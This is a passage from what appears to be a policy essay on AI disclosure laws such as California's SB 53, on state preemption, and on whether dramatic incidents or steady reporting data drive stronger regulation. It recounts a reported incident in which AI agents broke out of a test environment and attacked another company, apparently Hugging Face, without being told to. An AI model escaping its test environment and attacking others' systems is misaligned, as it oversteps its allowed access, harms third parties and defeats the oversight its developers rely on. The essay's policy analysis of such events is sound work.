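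So far, events in California suggest the opposite. Less than 14 months after signing SB 53, the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, recommended standards and shutdown powers. By then OpenAI was asking for a stronger version of a law it had opposed. In Congress, the June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but by December none of the leading proposals would override a stronger state law.

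But 2026 was an unusual year, and California might have gone further sooner without SB 53. If the summer had been quiet, Newsom would have had little reason to issue his order, and a short annual summary listing few incidents could have become an argument for leaving the law alone. The worry that a disclosure law delays stronger rules is therefore most serious when nothing dramatic happens.

Legislators can reduce this danger when they write the disclosure law. They could require a public hearing and a recorded vote on the agency's recommendations within six months, or let the recommendations take effect unless the Legislature rejects them. The second option would be much stronger, but it would give the agency considerable power, and a court might ask whether the Legislature had set clear enough limits on that power. These protections would be most important in a disclosure law that also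 stops states from going further.

### Do dramatic incidents matter more than data?

Companies and officials may wonder why they should bother with reports if an alarming story can do in three months what years of reports cannot. Rules written after a dramatic event also tend to fit that event. OpenAI's proposed definition focused on breaking into other organizations' systems, and Newsom's order called for a definition that covered recent incidents. Neither would help officials notice a model that gradually made lending less fair. In November the forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would quickly change which policies politicians were willing to consider (quoted in Hashim and colleagues). The rule that followed such a disruption might mostly cover banks or aircraft.

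One reply is that a single incident can be very good evidence. Before July, people could reasonably doubt that AI agents would break out of a test environment and attack another company without being told to, and one well-documented case removed that doubt. But it couldn't show how often this happens or which safeguard would prevent it most cheaply. Legislators need data to answer those questions, and they can't collect it in the weeks after an incident if nobody was recording it beforehand.

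Dramatic events can also lead to better data, as when the Bhopal disaster prompted Congress to create the Toxics Release Inventory. In California, officials based the most ambitious proposal on a forecast rather than an accident. Nobody had yet reported a model that designed its successor without human input, but the companies' disclosures about their progress in automating research supported the forecast.

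The practical approach is for a legislature to prepare the rule before an incident. Suppose it had already debated the sample trigger and seen a year of test results from several developers. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it could check how many models would have exceeded the threshold and judge whether 1% was too high. Without those results, it would have to choose a number quickly, probably with advice from the company whose model had caused the problem.
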